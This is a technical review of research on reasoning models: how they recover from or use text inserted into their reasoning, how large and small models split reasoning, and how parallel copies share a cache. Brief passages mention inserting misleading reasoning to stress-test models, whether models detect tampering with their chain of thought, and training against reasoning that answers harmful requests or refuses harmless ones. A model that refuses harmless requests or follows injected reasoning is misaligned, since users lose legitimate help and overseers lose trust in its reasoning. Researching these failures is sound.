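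R1-Qwen-1.5B sometimes moved away from a correct answer that was already in its reasoning. When it received 80% of a trace, that portion contained the correct answer in 46.2% of cases, but the model finished with the correct answer in only 43.0%. Qwen3-1.7B scored lower with hints from Qwen3-235B (25.6%) than with hints from DeepSeek-R1 (33.4%), even though it had been trained partly on Qwen3-235B's output.

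In programming, scores on the shared problems ranged from 20.9% to 47.3%. To measure how much of this came from the models' own further reasoning, Li and Goyal closed the thinking section right after the hint and made each model answer at once. The results support a narrower conclusion than their claim that the models cannot genuinely continue the reasoning. With 80% of the guide's trace, three of the seven models did no better by continuing than by answering immediately. With 20%, all seven did better by continuing, though some only slightly. OpenThinker3-1.5B solved 29.4% of its previously unsolved problems when it could continue and 10.4% when it could not.

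### Why partial traces help in other experiments

These scores seem to conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose receivers often finished a competition problem from an incomplete trace. The results differ partly because the studies count different things. Cheng and colleagues' 88.11% figure for early successes excludes every failure and may include problems that the receiver could have solved alone. Guidability is measured only on problems the model can't solve alone, and it includes all the failures on them.

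That can't be the whole explanation, because many of Cheng and colleagues' receivers solved problems they had failed alone. Judging by the receivers' own scores across 90 AIME problems and all twelve pairs of models, a receiver working alone would have failed in about 700 cases. The 494 successes from prefixes without the answer therefore suggest a success rate of about 70%, compared with less than 10% on Li and Goyal's shared problems.

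The problems differ in difficulty. A model with 1.7 billion parameters may be able to solve a competition problem that one with 0.6 billion cannot. Ten models, including two with 32 billion parameters, had failed nearly every attempt at Li and Goyal's shared problems.

Cheng and colleagues' scoring also favours their receivers, since it counts a success if the receiver is right at any prefix before the answer appears. A receiver that fails with 20%, 40% and 60% of a trace and succeeds with 80% would count as one success in their analysis but score 25% in Li and Goyal's average over lengths.

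Some of Li and Goyal's hints may also have been wrong. They describe the guides' reasoning as correct, but on the problems that R1-Qwen-32B could not solve, only 22.6% of the hints contained the right answer after 80% of the trace. Cheng and colleagues' providers had usually stated the answer by about that point on AIME. Many of Li and Goyal's guides may never have reached the right answer on the hardest problems, and in those cases a receiver's failure doesn't show that it can't use a correct hint.

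Unfamiliar text does not seem to be the obstacle. When Li and Goyal gave hints on problems that the models could solve every time, all 15 models still got between 98.1% and 99.7% right. The opening of another model's reasoning therefore rarely makes a model fail a problem it can solve on its own.

Hints can help with hard problems when they come from a correct solution. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), a model's success rate on MATH problems that it rarely solved rose from 9.1% without help to 79.0% with the full solution prefix, though a full prefix leaves the model little to work out. *POPE* (2026) used short prefixes in training. For each hard problem, the researchers found a prefix of a correct solution that was just long enough for the model to succeed once. They then trained the model on problems with and without these prefixes, and it gradually learned to solve some of the hard problems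 unaided. They instructed the model to study the partial solution and continue from it, while Li and Goyal placed theirs in the model's thinking without comment. Nobody has shown how much of the difference in results comes from the instruction.

These results suggest that models can often use a correct partial trace when a problem is near the limit of their ability. The low scores in Li and Goyal came from problems well beyond that limit, and some of the hints may have been bad.

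### How training changes both abilities

The 15 models differ in size, training data and training method, so comparing them cannot show why some recover better than others. Li and Goyal therefore trained their own small models and changed one factor at a time.

They first varied the teacher in distillation, training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. They kept only traces that ended in correct answers. The students of AM-Thinking-32B matched the others in accuracy and guidability, but after 300 training steps their recoverability was significantly lower, like their teacher's. A 7-billion-parameter student had the same weakness.

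Li and Goyal treat the training traces as free of errors, and infer that a teacher passes on its fragility through its style of reasoning. But they established only that the final answers were correct, and they did not identify which feature of the style is responsible. The paraphrasing result from von Recum and colleagues suggests that it may be how often a trace expresses doubt, but testing this would require comparing the teachers' traces directly.

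Reinforcement learning then repaired much of the damage. Once further distillation had stopped helping the students of AM-Thinking-32B, Li and Goyal trained them with GRPO, which has a model attempt each problem several times and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Recoverability improved by 15.3% to 28.9%, which closed the gap with the other teachers' students. Accuracy improved by 5.4% to 7.6% and guidability by 8.3% to 8.7%. Li and Goyal suggest that distillation shows a model only successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning also exposes it to attempts that go wrong and rewards it for getting back on track. Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably fix the problem, though, since AM-Thinking-32B had itself been through it and still recovered only 33.4% of the time.

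The amount of training data affected how predictable recoverability was. LIMO-32B's developers trained it on 817 carefully selected examples, and it had the worst mathematics recoverability of all 15 models. Li and Goyal trained some 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 600 and about 800 selected examples, and others on sets of 8,000 and 8,800 less strictly selected ones. The small sets didn't always produce worse recovery, but checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from those runs differed greatly in recoverability even when their benchmark scores were similar. Checkpoints trained on the large sets were much more consistent. A developer who chose a checkpoint by benchmark score alone could therefore pick one that recovers poorly.

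Training aimed directly at recovery has produced much larger gains. In GASP, a method by Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, one model alternates between rewriting part of its own correct trace to cause a wrong answer and practising reaching the right answer from the altered trace. At first it almost never recovers, so there are few successes to reward. The researchers also show the model both the original and altered passages, have it write a correction, and train it to produce that correction when it sees only the altered version. Recovery from GPT-5's misleading passages rose from 12.4–14.7% to 95.6–98.7% across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Without the self-written corrections, it reached only 34.4–44.4%. Accuracy on unaltered problems also improved.

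A model that ignored every insertion would score perfectly on recoverability but could never use a hint. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, found a mild version of this trade-off. For each of a set of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly always solved, they took one of its rare wrong attempts, cut it at a point from which the model succeeded about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, and it recovered better from misleading openings. But correct openings helped it less than they helped models without this training, because it was more likely to depart from them.

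*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) applies recovery training to unsafe reasoning, which Li and Goyal did not test. The researchers start some training attempts with reasoning that favours answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one.

### Newer and larger models

The 15 models are small and old by current standards. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four larger ones: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. It measured whether a model detects that someone has altered its trace. This differs from recovery, because a model may return to the problem without mentioning the interruption.

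The researchers altered half of the traces and asked the models which ones had changed. In early trials, when the models weren't warned about possible changes, they did no better than chance. With a warning, they did only modestly better, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a trace or replaced all of it with another model's. They were about as good at spotting changes in other models' traces as in their own. They therefore seem poor at recognizing their own reasoning, and would have trouble weighting a hint by who wrote it.

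When Napa and colleagues told models that one irrelevant step had been added, the models located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on MMLU-Pro. For a deleted or paraphrased step, accuracy was in the low single digits. Models also found it much harder to detect an added step that was on topic but didn't follow from the previous one. Detection thus varies with the type of insertion, much as recovery seems to, and success with unrelated text is little evidence that a model can detect subtler changes.

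Napa and colleagues suspect that the leading closed models would do best at this, but they could not check because the companies do not let customers write text into a model's thinking. Outside researchers cannot run Li and Goyal's tests on those models for the same reason.

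## Splitting one line of reasoning between a large and a small model

In Li and Goyal's tests, a model has to continue from whatever text the experimenter inserts. A system that divides a reasoning trace between two models can instead check a piece of reasoning before adding it, or choose in advance which model should write it. The usual aim is to reduce latency by leaving routine steps to a small, fast model.

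### Drafting and checking tokens

An older technique, speculative decoding, divides work this way at the level of tokens. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) had a small model guess the next few tokens and a large model check all the guesses in one run. Checking is faster than writing because a model can compute the probabilities of several given tokens at once, but has to write new ones in sequence.

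Suppose the small model drafts a token to which it gives probability $q$ and the large model gives probability $p$. The system keeps the token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

If it rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft. It then draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small model does, with each token's chance proportional to the difference.

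In the gem problem, say the small model gives 140 and 210 rubies a 50% chance each, while the large model gives them 90% and 10%. The system always keeps a draft of 140. It keeps a draft of 210 one time in five and otherwise replaces it with 140. The text then contains 210 in 50% × 1/5 = 10% of cases, as it would if the large model had written it. Leviathan and colleagues proved that this match holds for any pair of models, so the speedup does not reduce accuracy. With an 11-billion-parameter model, they got output of the same quality two to three times as fast. The method uses more computation in total because the work on rejected drafts is wasted.

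This guarantee is stricter than reasoning requires. A small model may write "so there are 140 rubies" where the large one would write "the number of rubies is 140", and a token-by-token check will often reject the draft. In *Speculative Thinking* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model had to replace nearly half the tokens drafted by a 7-billion-parameter one. *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* (2025) argues that a step only needs to have the right meaning. To illustrate this, the researchers replaced more than half of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's steps with equivalent ones from a smaller model.

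### Drafting and checking whole steps

*SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies the draft-and-check idea to whole steps of reasoning. The small model writes the next step, typically a sentence or so, and the large model scores its usefulness from 0 to 9. If the score reaches a threshold, for example 7, the step stays in the trace and the small model drafts the next one. Otherwise, the large model replaces the step with its own. The score is a single token, so a check takes about as long as writing one or two tokens.

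Unlike speculative decoding, SpecReason can change the answer, because an accepted step may differ from anything the large model would have written. Pan and colleagues accept this risk because reasoning models often correct their own mistakes.

The SpecReason experiments paired two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1-Preview, with two 1.5-billion-parameter models, and compared SpecReason against each model alone and against speculative decoding. On AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA, SpecReason was 1.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the large model alone, and the small models wrote between 36.5% and 80.0% of the steps. Using speculative decoding for the steps the large model rewrote reduced latency further, to 8.8% to 58.0% below that of speculative decoding alone.

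The threshold sets the balance between speed and accuracy. On a sample of AIME problems, raising it from 3 to 7 increased accuracy from 22.3% to 39.3%, but the average time per problem rose from 109 to 262 seconds.

SpecReason was also 0.4 to 9.0 points more accurate than the large model alone, even though a weaker model does some of the reasoning. Much of the gain probably comes from the limit of 8,192 tokens per trace. The small models write more concisely, so the shared trace is more likely to reach an answer before the limit. For one pair of models on AIME, the advantage was 16.2 points with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 4.7 points with 8,192.

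### When drafting saves time

To see where the time goes, take an invented example in which a trace has 10,000 tokens in 50 equal steps. The large model takes 25 milliseconds per token and the small one takes 5, so a 200-token step takes 5 seconds on the large model and 1 second on the small one. Checking a draft takes 50 milliseconds, and the large model accepts 60% of the drafts.

Working alone, the large model needs 250 seconds for 50 steps at 5 seconds each. In the shared version, the small model drafts all 50 steps in 50 seconds, the checks take 2.5 seconds, and the large model rewrites the 20 rejected steps in 100 seconds. The shared version takes 152.5 seconds in total, so it is about 1.6 times as fast.

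In general, with $K$ steps, a drafting time of $d$ per step, a checking time of $v$, a writing time of $w$ for the large model and an acceptance rate of $a$, the total time is

$$T = K\left[d + v + (1-a)\,w\right]$$

The system saves time only if $a$ is greater than $(d+v)/w$. In the example, this threshold is 1.05/5, or 21%. Below that rate, the rejected drafts add more time than the accepted ones save. If the large model rejected every draft, the problem would take 302.5 seconds.

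SpecReason must accept a larger share of drafts to break even on time when the two models are closer in speed. In tests reported in *GlimpRouter* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model took 105 seconds per AIME problem and a 32-billion-parameter model took 220. If their traces were about equally long, drafting a step took nearly half as long as writing it with the large model, so SpecReason had to accept about 48% of drafts to break even. With the strictest threshold, it accepted 49% but averaged 249 seconds per problem, longer than the large model alone.

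Hardware also affects the ratio. When Pan and colleagues moved to faster processors to run a 70-billion-parameter model, the small model sped up much less than the large one.

The formula also assumes that sharing doesn't change the length of the trace. With the 70-billion-parameter model, SpecReason was 1.5 times as fast even though the small model wrote only 23.2% of the steps. Skipping that share of the large model's work would make SpecReason at most 1.3 times as fast, even if drafts and checks took no time. The rest of the gain probably came from shorter traces.

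A longer shared trace can also cancel the time saved. In the invented example, each step takes 3.05 seconds on average, so the saving disappears if the trace grows from 50 steps to 82, an increase of 64%. Von Recum and colleagues found that one unrelated step could make the rest of a trace up to 74% longer.

### When the check lets a wrong step through

*ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026) tested SpecReason with a much higher limit of about 32,000 tokens, and the accuracy gains disappeared. With a threshold of 7, a pair of DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters solved 38.3% of AIME problems, while the larger model alone solved 68.5%. Raising the threshold to 9 increased the pair's accuracy to 60.2%, but the pair then ran at 0.82 times the speed of the larger model alone. Results were similarly poor with two Qwen3 models.

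Liu and He were testing a rival to their own method, and they used a different large model from those in Pan and colleagues' main tests. This matters because models differ in how well they judge. Pan and colleagues also had to use stricter thresholds for Skywork and the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Still, neither threshold Liu and He tried gave both high accuracy and a speedup.

Liu and He attribute the loss of accuracy to wrong steps that read well. Suppose the small model misreads the gem problem and writes "35 more rubies, so 210", and the large model accepts it. The next draft, "twice 210 is 420 emeralds", is correct arithmetic and follows from the text, so the large model is likely to accept it too. An early mistake does the most damage because more of the solution depends on it. Liu and He add that the large model may later detect the mistake but the small one usually can't,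 so the large model keeps rejecting the small model's drafts, which also slows the system down.

One defence is to have the large model write the opening steps. When Pan and colleagues had it write the first 40 on a set of AIME problems, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 37.3% and the time increased from 270 to 293 seconds. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes another defence for models that use tools. The small model drafts several steps, and the large model keeps only those before the first error, because later steps may depend on that error even if they look valid.

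These precautions depend on a judge that can distinguish sound steps from ones that only sound familiar. Pan and colleagues found that the large model's scores broadly agreed with those of a model trained to grade mathematical steps, particularly for bad steps. But the two models may have the same weaknesses, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores are correct. Zeng and colleagues found that such scores cluster near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to set a useful threshold. Liu and He's results are consistent with a preference for fluent text, but a judge might also miss errors because the mathematics is too hard for it. Their accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

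Other systems therefore avoid asking for a score. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) accepts a step if its tokens have high probability under the model and draw on the problem or on earlier accepted steps. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) compares the draft with the large model's internal states.

ConfSpec replaces the score with a comparison. The small model drafts five steps, and the large model writes its own version of each in parallel. The small model then decides whether the two versions mean the same thing. If it is less than 90% confident, the large model decides. With the DeepSeek pair, ConfSpec matched the large model's accuracy on AIME at 1.73 times its speed. Lowering the confidence threshold to 80% reduced accuracy from 68.8% to 49.4%.

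ConfSpec saves time but not computation, because the large model writes a version of every drafted step. With the Qwen3 pair, it ran on average at 1.30 times the large model's speed, slower than ordinary speculative decoding at 1.37 times. Using both together gave 1.65 times the large model's speed.

### Choosing the writer from the first token

SpecReason wastes time whenever the small model writes a full step that the large model then rejects. GlimpRouter, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in January 2026, makes the decision before either model writes the step. The small model computes probabilities for the step's first token, and the system measures how spread out they are by their entropy:

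$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ that could come first. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens have half each. If the entropy is above a threshold (0.9 in the main results), the large model writes the step, and otherwise the small model does. The large model always writes the final answer.

In one AIME problem, the small model had to find the binary form of 2024. When it had to choose a method, it started with "Maybe" and the entropy of that first token was 1.90, so the large model took over and proposed dividing by 2 repeatedly. The small model then did the divisions, with entropies close to zero. Across many traces, the two models' versions of a step became less alike as the first token's entropy rose.

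In the invented example, if the small model again writes 60% of the steps, GlimpRouter takes about 130 seconds, because it avoids 20 discarded drafts and all the checks.

The next table shows Zeng and colleagues' results with Qwen3-4B as the small model and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the large one. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. RSD uses a separately trained model to score drafted steps, and SpecCoT has the large model choose among several drafts. Each cell gives accuracy and average time per problem.

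| Method | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 45.0%, 105 s | 61.1%, 76 s | 43.7%, 94 s |
| Large model alone | 46.7%, 220 s | 61.6%, 176 s | 46.9%, 214 s |
| Random choice | 48.3%, 147 s | 62.5%, 114 s | 47.0%, 131 s |
| RSD | 45.8%, 171 s | 63.6%, 146 s | 45.7%, 178 s |
| SpecCoT | 50.0%, 175 s | 62.8%, 135 s | 47.1%, 165 s |
| SpecReason | 49.2%, 169 s | 63.8%, 213 s | 47.6%, 189 s |
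| GlimpRouter | 51.7%, 163 s | 64.0%, 129 s | 48.3%, 160 s |

GlimpRouter has the highest accuracy in every column, but the margins are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, each run four times, and GlimpRouter's lead over SpecReason is three correct answers out of 120. Choosing the model for each step at random also did slightly better than using the large model alone, and took less time than GlimpRouter. So with these two models, it doesn't matter very much which one writes each step.

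The method of choosing between the models matters more when the small model is weak. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the small one, random choice scored 28.3% on AIME 2025 and GlimpRouter scored 39.2%, both below the large model's 46.7%.

Zeng and colleagues attribute GlimpRouter's advantage over the large model alone to the large model correcting the small model's mistakes. In one trace, the small model wrote that a path with four changes of direction has four straight segments, and the large model corrected the count to five in the next step. But GlimpRouter never checks a finished step, so the large model took over only because the small one was uncertain about how to continue. A mistake that the small model makes and continues from confidently would go unnoticed.

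The token limit is another likely reason for the advantage. Zeng and colleagues also stopped traces at 8,192 tokens, and their large DeepSeek model solved 57.5% of the AIME 2024 problems. With Liu and He's higher limit, it solved 68.5%, more than the 60.8% that GlimpRouter solved under the 8,192-token limit. Nobody has yet shown that GlimpRouter beats a large model that has enough tokens to finish its reasoning.

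On AIME 2025, speculative decoding alone cut the large model's time from 220 to 149 seconds, more than GlimpRouter did. Using both took 130 seconds, so GlimpRouter is most useful as an addition to speculative decoding.

### Giving a small model occasional help

*MentorCollab* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) instead starts with a small model and aims to make it more accurate while keeping its answers short. The small model writes the text, and at a random 25% of positions the system compares the small model's next word with the one a large model would write. If the words differ, each model writes a 16-token continuation and the system chooses one. In one version, the small model makes the choice without labels showing which model wrote each continuation. In the other, a small trained network chooses based on the small model's internal state.

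The researchers tested five small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) and three large reasoning models (14 to 70 billion) on benchmarks covering mathematics, graduate-level knowledge and commonsense reasoning. Averaged over the large models, accuracy improved in 12 of the 15 combinations of small model and subject, by up to 8 points. The average gain was 3.0 points.

The main results apply only to very short answers, because Wang and colleagues stopped every model after 512 tokens. Qwen3-32B rarely finished its reasoning within that limit, so it solved only 3.2% of the mathematics problems. Fragments of its reasoning still helped Qwen3-8B-Base improve from 43.6% to 46.8%. The limit badly hurt rival methods that let the large model take over for longer. R-Stitch, which switches to the large model when the small one is uncertain, scored 3.0% with the same pair, and Nudging scored 26.0%.

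With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Nudging outperformed MentorCollab for one of the three pairs tested, 56.2% to 45.4%. Even that limit is low for a reasoning model. Qwen3-32B solved 49.4% of the problems within it, but solved 92.5% of a standard selection from the same collection in Liu and He's tests, which allowed up to 37,000 tokens.

Help from the large model can also lower a small model's score. On the commonsense questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 53.1% alone and between 38.2% and 50.2% with help. Checking the large model's suggestions helped strong small models but made some weaker ones accept too few of them.

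Wang and colleagues measure efficiency by the share of the final text that the large model wrote, which averaged 18.4%. This share excludes the large model's rejected suggestions and the words it computed only for comparison. In one pair of models, the two disagreed and wrote competing continuations at about 5% of positions. At that rate and the speeds in the invented example, the large model would spend about 25 milliseconds per token of final text, the same as if it wrote all the text itself. MentorCollab can therefore save time only if the text is much shorter than the large model's own trace would be.

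### Training models to hand over to each other

SpecReason, GlimpRouter and MentorCollab control the exchange between models from outside, with fixed rules. In *Collaborative Learning and Reasoning over Model Slices* (October 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues instead trained the models to decide when to hand over. They replaced Qwen3-14B with three smaller models from the same family, with about 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These "slices" are separate models, not parts of Qwen3-14B. After each contribution, the active model chooses whether to continue, pass the work to one of the others or stop.

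Training had two stages. First, three copies of the 8-billion-parameter model solved problems together, and the slices learned to imitate their exchanges. The slices then worked on problems themselves while Qwen3-14B scored each step for the quality of its reasoning and of its decision to continue, hand over or stop. For step $t$, the reward combined the average of those two scores, $s_t$, with the result on the whole task:

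$$r_t = \alpha\, r_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_t$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much the final result counts, so a model can get credit for a good handover even if the team's final answer is wrong.

The trained team beat Qwen3-14B on all ten measures across five benchmarks, by an average of 2.4 points. On MATH, it scored 78.4%, compared with 74.6% for the larger model. Part of this lead comes from the training itself. When the researchers also trained Qwen3-14B, using its own feedback, the team's average lead shrank to about 1.1 points, and the single model did better on programming.

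Without any training, the team scored 9.4 points lower on average, about 7 points below the untrained Qwen3-14B. Dividing the work among different models therefore hurt performance until they had learned how to do it. Omitting only the first training stage lowered the score by almost as much, 8.9 points. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the team's first answers were better without that stage, but the number of wrong first answers it later corrected fell from 594 to 171. The demonstrations seem to have taught the models how to use each other's work more than how to solve problems.

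The models also settled into different roles. On MuSiQue, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to hand over its work 96% of the time, up from 48%, and the largest model usually gave the final answer. On a set of arithmetic problems, the 4-billion-parameter model gave most of the final answers. Correct answers could still be lost in handovers. When one appeared during an exchange, the final answer was wrong in about a fifth of cases on MuSiQue, compared with 2% on MATH.

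The team has nearly the same total number of parameters as Qwen3-14B, but it needed between 1.8 and 4.1 model calls per question on average, and each new model has to read what the others have written. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this adds latency and memory use that their measure of compute, a count of output tokens weighted by model size, does not capture.

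## Copies of a model that read each other's reasoning as it is written

When two models take turns on a trace, each has to wait for the other to stop and then read what it wrote. Copies of one model can avoid both delays. Because they have the same weights, each can use cache entries another copy has computed, and all can write at once. *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) and Group Think (Hsu and colleagues), which appeared within weeks of each other, proposed ways to do this that require identical models.

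### How Hogwild! arranges the cache

Hogwild! calls the copies workers and names the first two Alice and Bob. With two workers, the cache has three blocks. The common block holds the instructions, the problem and every paragraph that either worker has finished. The second block holds the paragraph Alice is writing, and the third holds Bob's. Each worker gets the common block first, then the other worker's unfinished paragraph, then its own, so that it can continue from where it left off.

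When a worker finishes a paragraph, the software moves that paragraph's cache entries to the end of the common block, where each paragraph has a header with the worker's name and a step number. The worker then starts a new paragraph in an empty block. As in a group chat, workers can read each other's finished paragraphs, but they can also read the ones still being written.

Rodionov and colleagues compared this with two simpler layouts. In one, each worker's text stayed together in a single long block. This did about as well in short runs but fell behind in longer ones, probably because thousands of tokens then separated a worker from the other's latest words. In the other, workers could read only each other's finished paragraphs. Accuracy was poor when the workers had little time but eventually caught up. Sharing every token immediately therefore seems to matter mainly in short runs.

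Hogwild! lets the workers decide how to divide the work. A prompt explains the shared cache and asks them to collaborate without repeating each other's work. They might split the problem, try different methods or check each other's results. Rodionov and colleagues found that reasoning models often concentrate on their own text and fail to notice that the other worker has found a mistake or already solved the problem. About every thousand tokens, the software therefore starts a randomly chosen worker's next paragraph with the question "am I doing redundant work? (yes/no)".

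### Rotating the query instead of the keys

The same token has a different position for each worker, which creates a problem. For each token in the cache, a model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To write the next token, it computes another list, the query, multiplies it with each key entry by entry, and adds up the products to get that token's attention score. The higher a token's score, the more its value influences what the model writes.

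Most current models encode positions by rotation. They group the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treat each pair as an arrow on a plane, and turn the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Turning two arrows by the same angle leaves their score unchanged, so position affects the score only through how far apart the tokens are.

Suppose the common block has five tokens, at positions 0 to 4. Alice has written two tokens of a new paragraph and Bob has written one. In Alice's order, Bob's token is at position 5 and Alice's latest token is at position 7. In Bob's order, Alice's paragraph comes first, so Bob's token is at position 7 and will move to 8 when Alice writes another. If the software rotated the stored keys to match these positions, it would have to rotate whole blocks again at every step, separately for each worker.

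To see how Hogwild! avoids this, let each position add a quarter turn, which takes $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. Real models use many pairs of numbers with different angles. Say that Bob's key is $(2, 1)$ before rotation and Alice's query is $(3, 1)$. The usual method turns the key five times, to $(-1, 2)$, and the query seven times, to $(1, -3)$. The score is

$$1 \times (-1) + (-3) \times 2 = -7$$

Hogwild! leaves the key at $(2, 1)$ and turns only the query, by the difference in positions. Two quarter turns take it to $(-3, -1)$, and the score is the same:

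$$(-3) \times 2 + (-1) \times 1 = -7$$

In general, if $R(i)$ is the rotation for position $i$, the query $q$ is at position $i_q$ and the key $k$ is at position $i_k$, then

$$R(i_q)\,q \cdot R(i_k)\,k = R(i_q - i_k)\,q \cdot k$$

All the keys in a block move together, so each worker needs only one rotated version of its query per block. With $n$ workers and $n + 1$ blocks, each step takes $n(n+1)$ rotations, or six for two workers, even if the blocks contain thousands of keys.

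The software could instead recompute every paragraph at its new position, but this would take more computation and could lose information. Alice's stored keys and values may reflect half a sentence that Bob was writing at the time. If the software recomputed the paragraphs in order, the keys and values for the first would no longer reflect the second.

### What two or more workers achieve

Rodionov and colleagues gave each method a budget of forward passes, which are single runs of the model that each add one token to every worker's text. When the budget ran out, the software gathered everything the workers had written and made the model answer immediately. The main tests used QwQ-32B without extra training.

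The first tests used 128 artificial tasks, each made of five unrelated grade-school questions from GSM8K. Several workers together solved more of the questions than one worker did in the same number of passes, so reading from a rearranged cache does not break the model's reasoning. These tasks are easy to divide, and an older method called Skeleton-of-Thought also sped them up. In that method, the model writes an outline and then fills in the points in parallel.

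The 817 mathematics problems in the LIMO set have no obvious division of labour, but two workers still reached a given accuracy in fewer passes than one, and three or four did better than two. A single worker given the Hogwild! prompt did about as well as ordinary reasoning, so the gain comes from having several workers rather than from the prompt. Two copies that worked independently before the model read both attempts did better than one copy, but did not outperform Hogwild!.

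Six workers did better than four at small budgets but levelled off at a somewhat lower accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues suspect that the six workers' combined output exceeded the length of text QwQ-32B was trained to handle, since six workers write about 49,000 tokens in 8,192 passes. They add that the prompt or the problems may also limit how many workers can be useful.

Results were similar for programming problems, olympiad problems and AIME 2025, and for larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. The comparison with independent copies on programming problems was uneven, because the independent copies always got up to 1,024 extra tokens to write the final program, whereas Hogwild! workers got them only if they had not produced an answer.

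Small models had more trouble, with Qwen3-1.7B and, to a lesser extent, Qwen3-4B losing track of the task. The result for Qwen3-1.7B is surprising because it recovered from 98.4% of the distractions in Li and Goyal's mathematics tests. A single interruption may be easier to handle than a steady stream of text from another worker, or the model may not have followed the long instructions.

### When workers repeat each other

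In one LIMO problem, the workers had to find the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. Bob calculated the value, 755,161, and found that it is 869 squared. Alice tried smaller cases and found a pattern: if the largest factor is $n$, the root is $n(n-3) + 1$, which also gives 869 for 31. When the software prompted Bob to check for redundant work, Bob answered that there was none, because Alice was confirming the pattern. The two workers had solved the same problem by different methods, so each result checked the other.

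Sometimes the question changed what a worker did. In a problem about a sequence, Bob replied that Alice was already computing the third term, then looked for a pattern instead. In other traces, the worker ignored the question and continued with phrases like "Let me proceed". Rodionov and colleagues report that models often detect redundancy when asked, but they do not count how often the models miss it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the larger models were likewise better at identifying unrelated reasoning when asked than at ignoring it.

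Rodionov and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the collaboration in traces from 1 (none) to 6 (ideal). Workers that shared every token scored higher than workers that shared only finished paragraphs, and independent workers scored lowest. The ratings do not measure whether the workers' reasoning was right.

### Group Think

In Group Think, as described earlier, each thread's next token depends on the problem and on everything all $N$ threads have written so far. This differs from a conversation in turns, which Hsu and colleagues write as

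$$X^{(n)} = \mathrm{Think}\left(I, X^{(1)}, \ldots, X^{(n-1)}\right)$$

Here thread $n$ needs the complete traces of all the threads before it. Group Think threads do not wait, but they choose tokens at the same moment without access to each other's choices. For each step, the probabilities multiply:

$$P\left(x_{k+1}^{(1)}, \ldots, x_{k+1}^{(N)} \mid I, X_k^{(1)}, \ldots, X_k^{(N)}\right) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P\left(x_{k+1}^{(n)} \mid I, X_k^{(1)}, \ldots, X_k^{(N)}\right)$$

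Two threads can therefore start the same subtask at the same time, and one has to drop it once the overlap becomes apparent. At the end, the model writes a final answer from the problem and all the threads.

Hsu and colleagues describe two implementations. The first is for a personal computer that handles one request at a time. It runs the threads as if they were separate requests in a batch, but lets each use the others' cache entries. Each thread's own text comes after the space reserved for the others. For example, with two threads of up to 50 tokens each, the other thread's tokens take positions 1 to 50 after the prompt, and a thread's own tokens take positions 51 to 100.

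The second implementation is for data centres, where a server processes many people's requests together. All the threads share one sequence, each with its own range of positions. In the paper's example, the first thread writes at positions 111 to 160 and the second at 171 to 220, and every step adds one token to each range. Standard attention software lets a new token use whatever is already in the cache, so the server can process Group Think requests alongside ordinary ones.

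Cesa, Hehn and colleagues (2026) point out in *LaneRoPE* that giving each thread a fixed range of positions forces the first thread to use tokens that come later than its own position, which never happens in ordinary training. Hogwild! avoids this problem by ordering the blocks differently for each worker, but this requires custom attention code.

### Counting how much of a task is complete

Hsu and colleagues measured completion coverage, the share of a task that the threads have completed between them. For a request to list $L$ different items, it is

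$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{distinct items written}}{L}\right)$$

If the task is to list 100 male names and the threads have written 60 different ones, coverage is 0.6. When Llama-3.1-8B ran $N$ threads, coverage at first grew about $N$ times as fast as with one thread, but growth slowed as the list neared completion. The threads were prompted only to avoid duplicates, but they also divided the names by origin, such as English, ancient Greek and Asian.

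The second task was to find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of five. Coverage was the share of correct entries in the 5 × 5 table of distances. Four threads of Llama-3.3-70B took about half as many steps as a single thread. The third task was programming, and GPT-4.1 judged what share of a program's required parts the threads had written correctly. A single thread levelled off well short of a full solution, while four or more threads nearly reached it.

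To isolate the effect of reading each other's text, Hsu and colleagues compared Group Think with the same number of independent threads. With short limits the two did about equally well, since coordination takes tokens. With more threads or longer limits, independent threads repeated each other more, and Group Think's lead grew. For example, two independent threads that each pick 50 names at random from the same pool of 100 cover 75 on average, while four that each pick 25 cover only about 68. Threads that never overlap would cover all 100 in both cases.

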